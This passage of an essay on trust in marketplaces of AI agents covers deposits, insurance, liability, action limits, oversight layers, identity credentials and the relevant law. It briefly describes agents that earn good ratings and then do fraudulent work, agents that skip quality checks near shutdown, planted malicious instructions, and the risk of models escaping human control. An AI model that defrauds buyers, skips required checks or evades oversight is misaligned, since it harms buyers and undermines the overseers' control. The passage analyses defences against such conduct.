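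Zhang and colleagues simulated deposits among 100 agents working in five fields. Dishonest agents first earned good ratings by writing code, then moved into security reviews and did bad work. When each agent had a single rating for all fields, these attacks succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 22% when buyers chose at random. A system that limited how far ratings carried over between fields, and destroyed deposits after proven fraud, cut the success rate to 3%, and attackers lost money on average. The simulation tested both measures together and assumed reliable proof of fraud, so it doesn't show how much the deposits contributed or how well they would work when proof is hard to get.

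Insurance can give a buyer who deals with a short-lived agent a long-lived company to claim from. Chan and colleagues suggest that insurers could estimate an agent's reliability from records of how often human overseers reject its actions. An insurer could then charge more to cover an agent with a poor record, or refuse to cover it. But the insurer can't raise the premium after the last order, so it would have to charge in advance for the risk that this order goes wrong, or make the operator pay part of any claim. Otherwise insurance would compensate the buyer but give the operator less reason to be careful.

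Making the principal legally liable also works when the parties don't expect to deal again, because a court can order payment for past harm. But the buyer must be able to find the principal, sue in a court that has power over them, and collect the money. Arbel and colleagues stress that principals may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a solvent principal may have been unable to prevent what the agent did. Liability would then compensate the buyer without making the agent more careful, though it could lead principals to use agents for fewer risky tasks.

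Limits on an agent's actions work regardless of its motives. A purchasing agent with a $100 limit can't lose more than $100, whether or not it knows it is about to shut down. Chan and colleagues also describe oversight layers, which flag risky actions so that a person or another program can reject them. The marketplace could run our translation agent's line-by-line check itself before delivering the document, so that the agent couldn't skip it. Such limits are harder to write when the quality of the work depends on judgement. Undoing the damage afterwards is even less reliable. *L3M*, for example, can restore files that an agent changed, but can't take back a request the agent has sent to a website.

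### The case against persistent identity

A marketplace that can trace every agent to a person can also keep a detailed record of what that person does. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Leaked records of which services an agent uses could also help attackers choose valuable targets and plant malicious instructions where the agent will read them.

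Identity systems tend to spread beyond their original purpose. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* gives the example of the US Social Security number, which was introduced in 1936 to track pension contributions. The card stated that people shouldn't use it for identification, but government agencies and later banks began requiring the number anyway. Identity systems can also fail. In India, some people entitled to food rations reportedly couldn't get them because the Aadhaar system's biometric check didn't recognise them.

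Whoever issues identities also decides who can take part in the market. DiResta expects private issuers to push for wider use of their credentials and warns that a few of them could control access to work or banking. In a survey DiResta helped conduct, more than 75% of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would use them for social media. People may accept more checking of agents that buy and sell than of agents that post comments.

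DiResta supports personhood credentials, which prove that someone is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer gives a person only one, and the person appears under a different pseudonym on each service. These credentials resemble Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A cheat couldn't return to the same marketplace, but other marketplaces wouldn't learn about the offence.

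DiResta wants several issuers and several ways to qualify, to avoid excluding people. This conflicts with the aim of stopping whitewashing. If a marketplace accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, a cheat can start again four times. The issuers could check for duplicates, but they would then have to share some of the information that the system is meant to keep separate.

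People can also sell or rent their credentials. DiResta expects a market in "mule" accounts like the one banks already face. An operator planning to cheat on its last orders could pay someone with no money to register the agent, and a court that traced the agent would find only that person. Issuers can also make mistakes or act dishonestly. According to DiResta, the founder of Humanity Protocol admitted in leaked audio that the company had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "human" IDs.

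Newcomers bear much of the burden of these safeguards. An A-corp would need registration and capital, and an honest operator with no record would still face suspicion. For small orders, escrow may be the better choice because it protects the buyer without identifying the seller. Identity matters more when the possible damage is much larger than any deposit the seller could afford.

### What the law and technical standards provide

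No A-corp exists yet. When Arbel and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the public registry that A-corps require didn't exist either, and Delaware law required company directors to be human. The nearest existing form is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a company governed partly by software, which Wyoming and Tennessee recognise by statute.

US law doesn't guarantee even thin identity for ordinary companies. Arbel and colleagues note that people can form a limited liability company in Delaware or Wyoming without naming its owners in the public filing, and that the Treasury exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Banks do have to identify their customers, so tracing a payment to an agent's account may be the best available way to identify its operator.

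California has two relevant laws. A 2018 law requires some bots to disclose that they are bots, but DiResta found no reported case of enforcement. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that a model will escape human control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how to attribute such an escape when one model runs as millions of instances. Utah recently adopted a digital identity framework that gives people control over what they disclose, but it doesn't cover agents.

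The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and its original text applies this duty from August 2026. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could become part of such notices. The duty doesn't require anyone to reveal who operates the agent or to keep the same identity from one job to the next. In a non-binding 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons" with their own liabilities.

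Some of the technology is already in everyday use. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and companies give software limited permissions that they can withdraw. The parts designed for agents are less mature. ERC-8004 includes a registry where independent validators could record whether an agent's work was sound, which is what a buyer would most need on the last order. As of May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks of the blockchains they studied.
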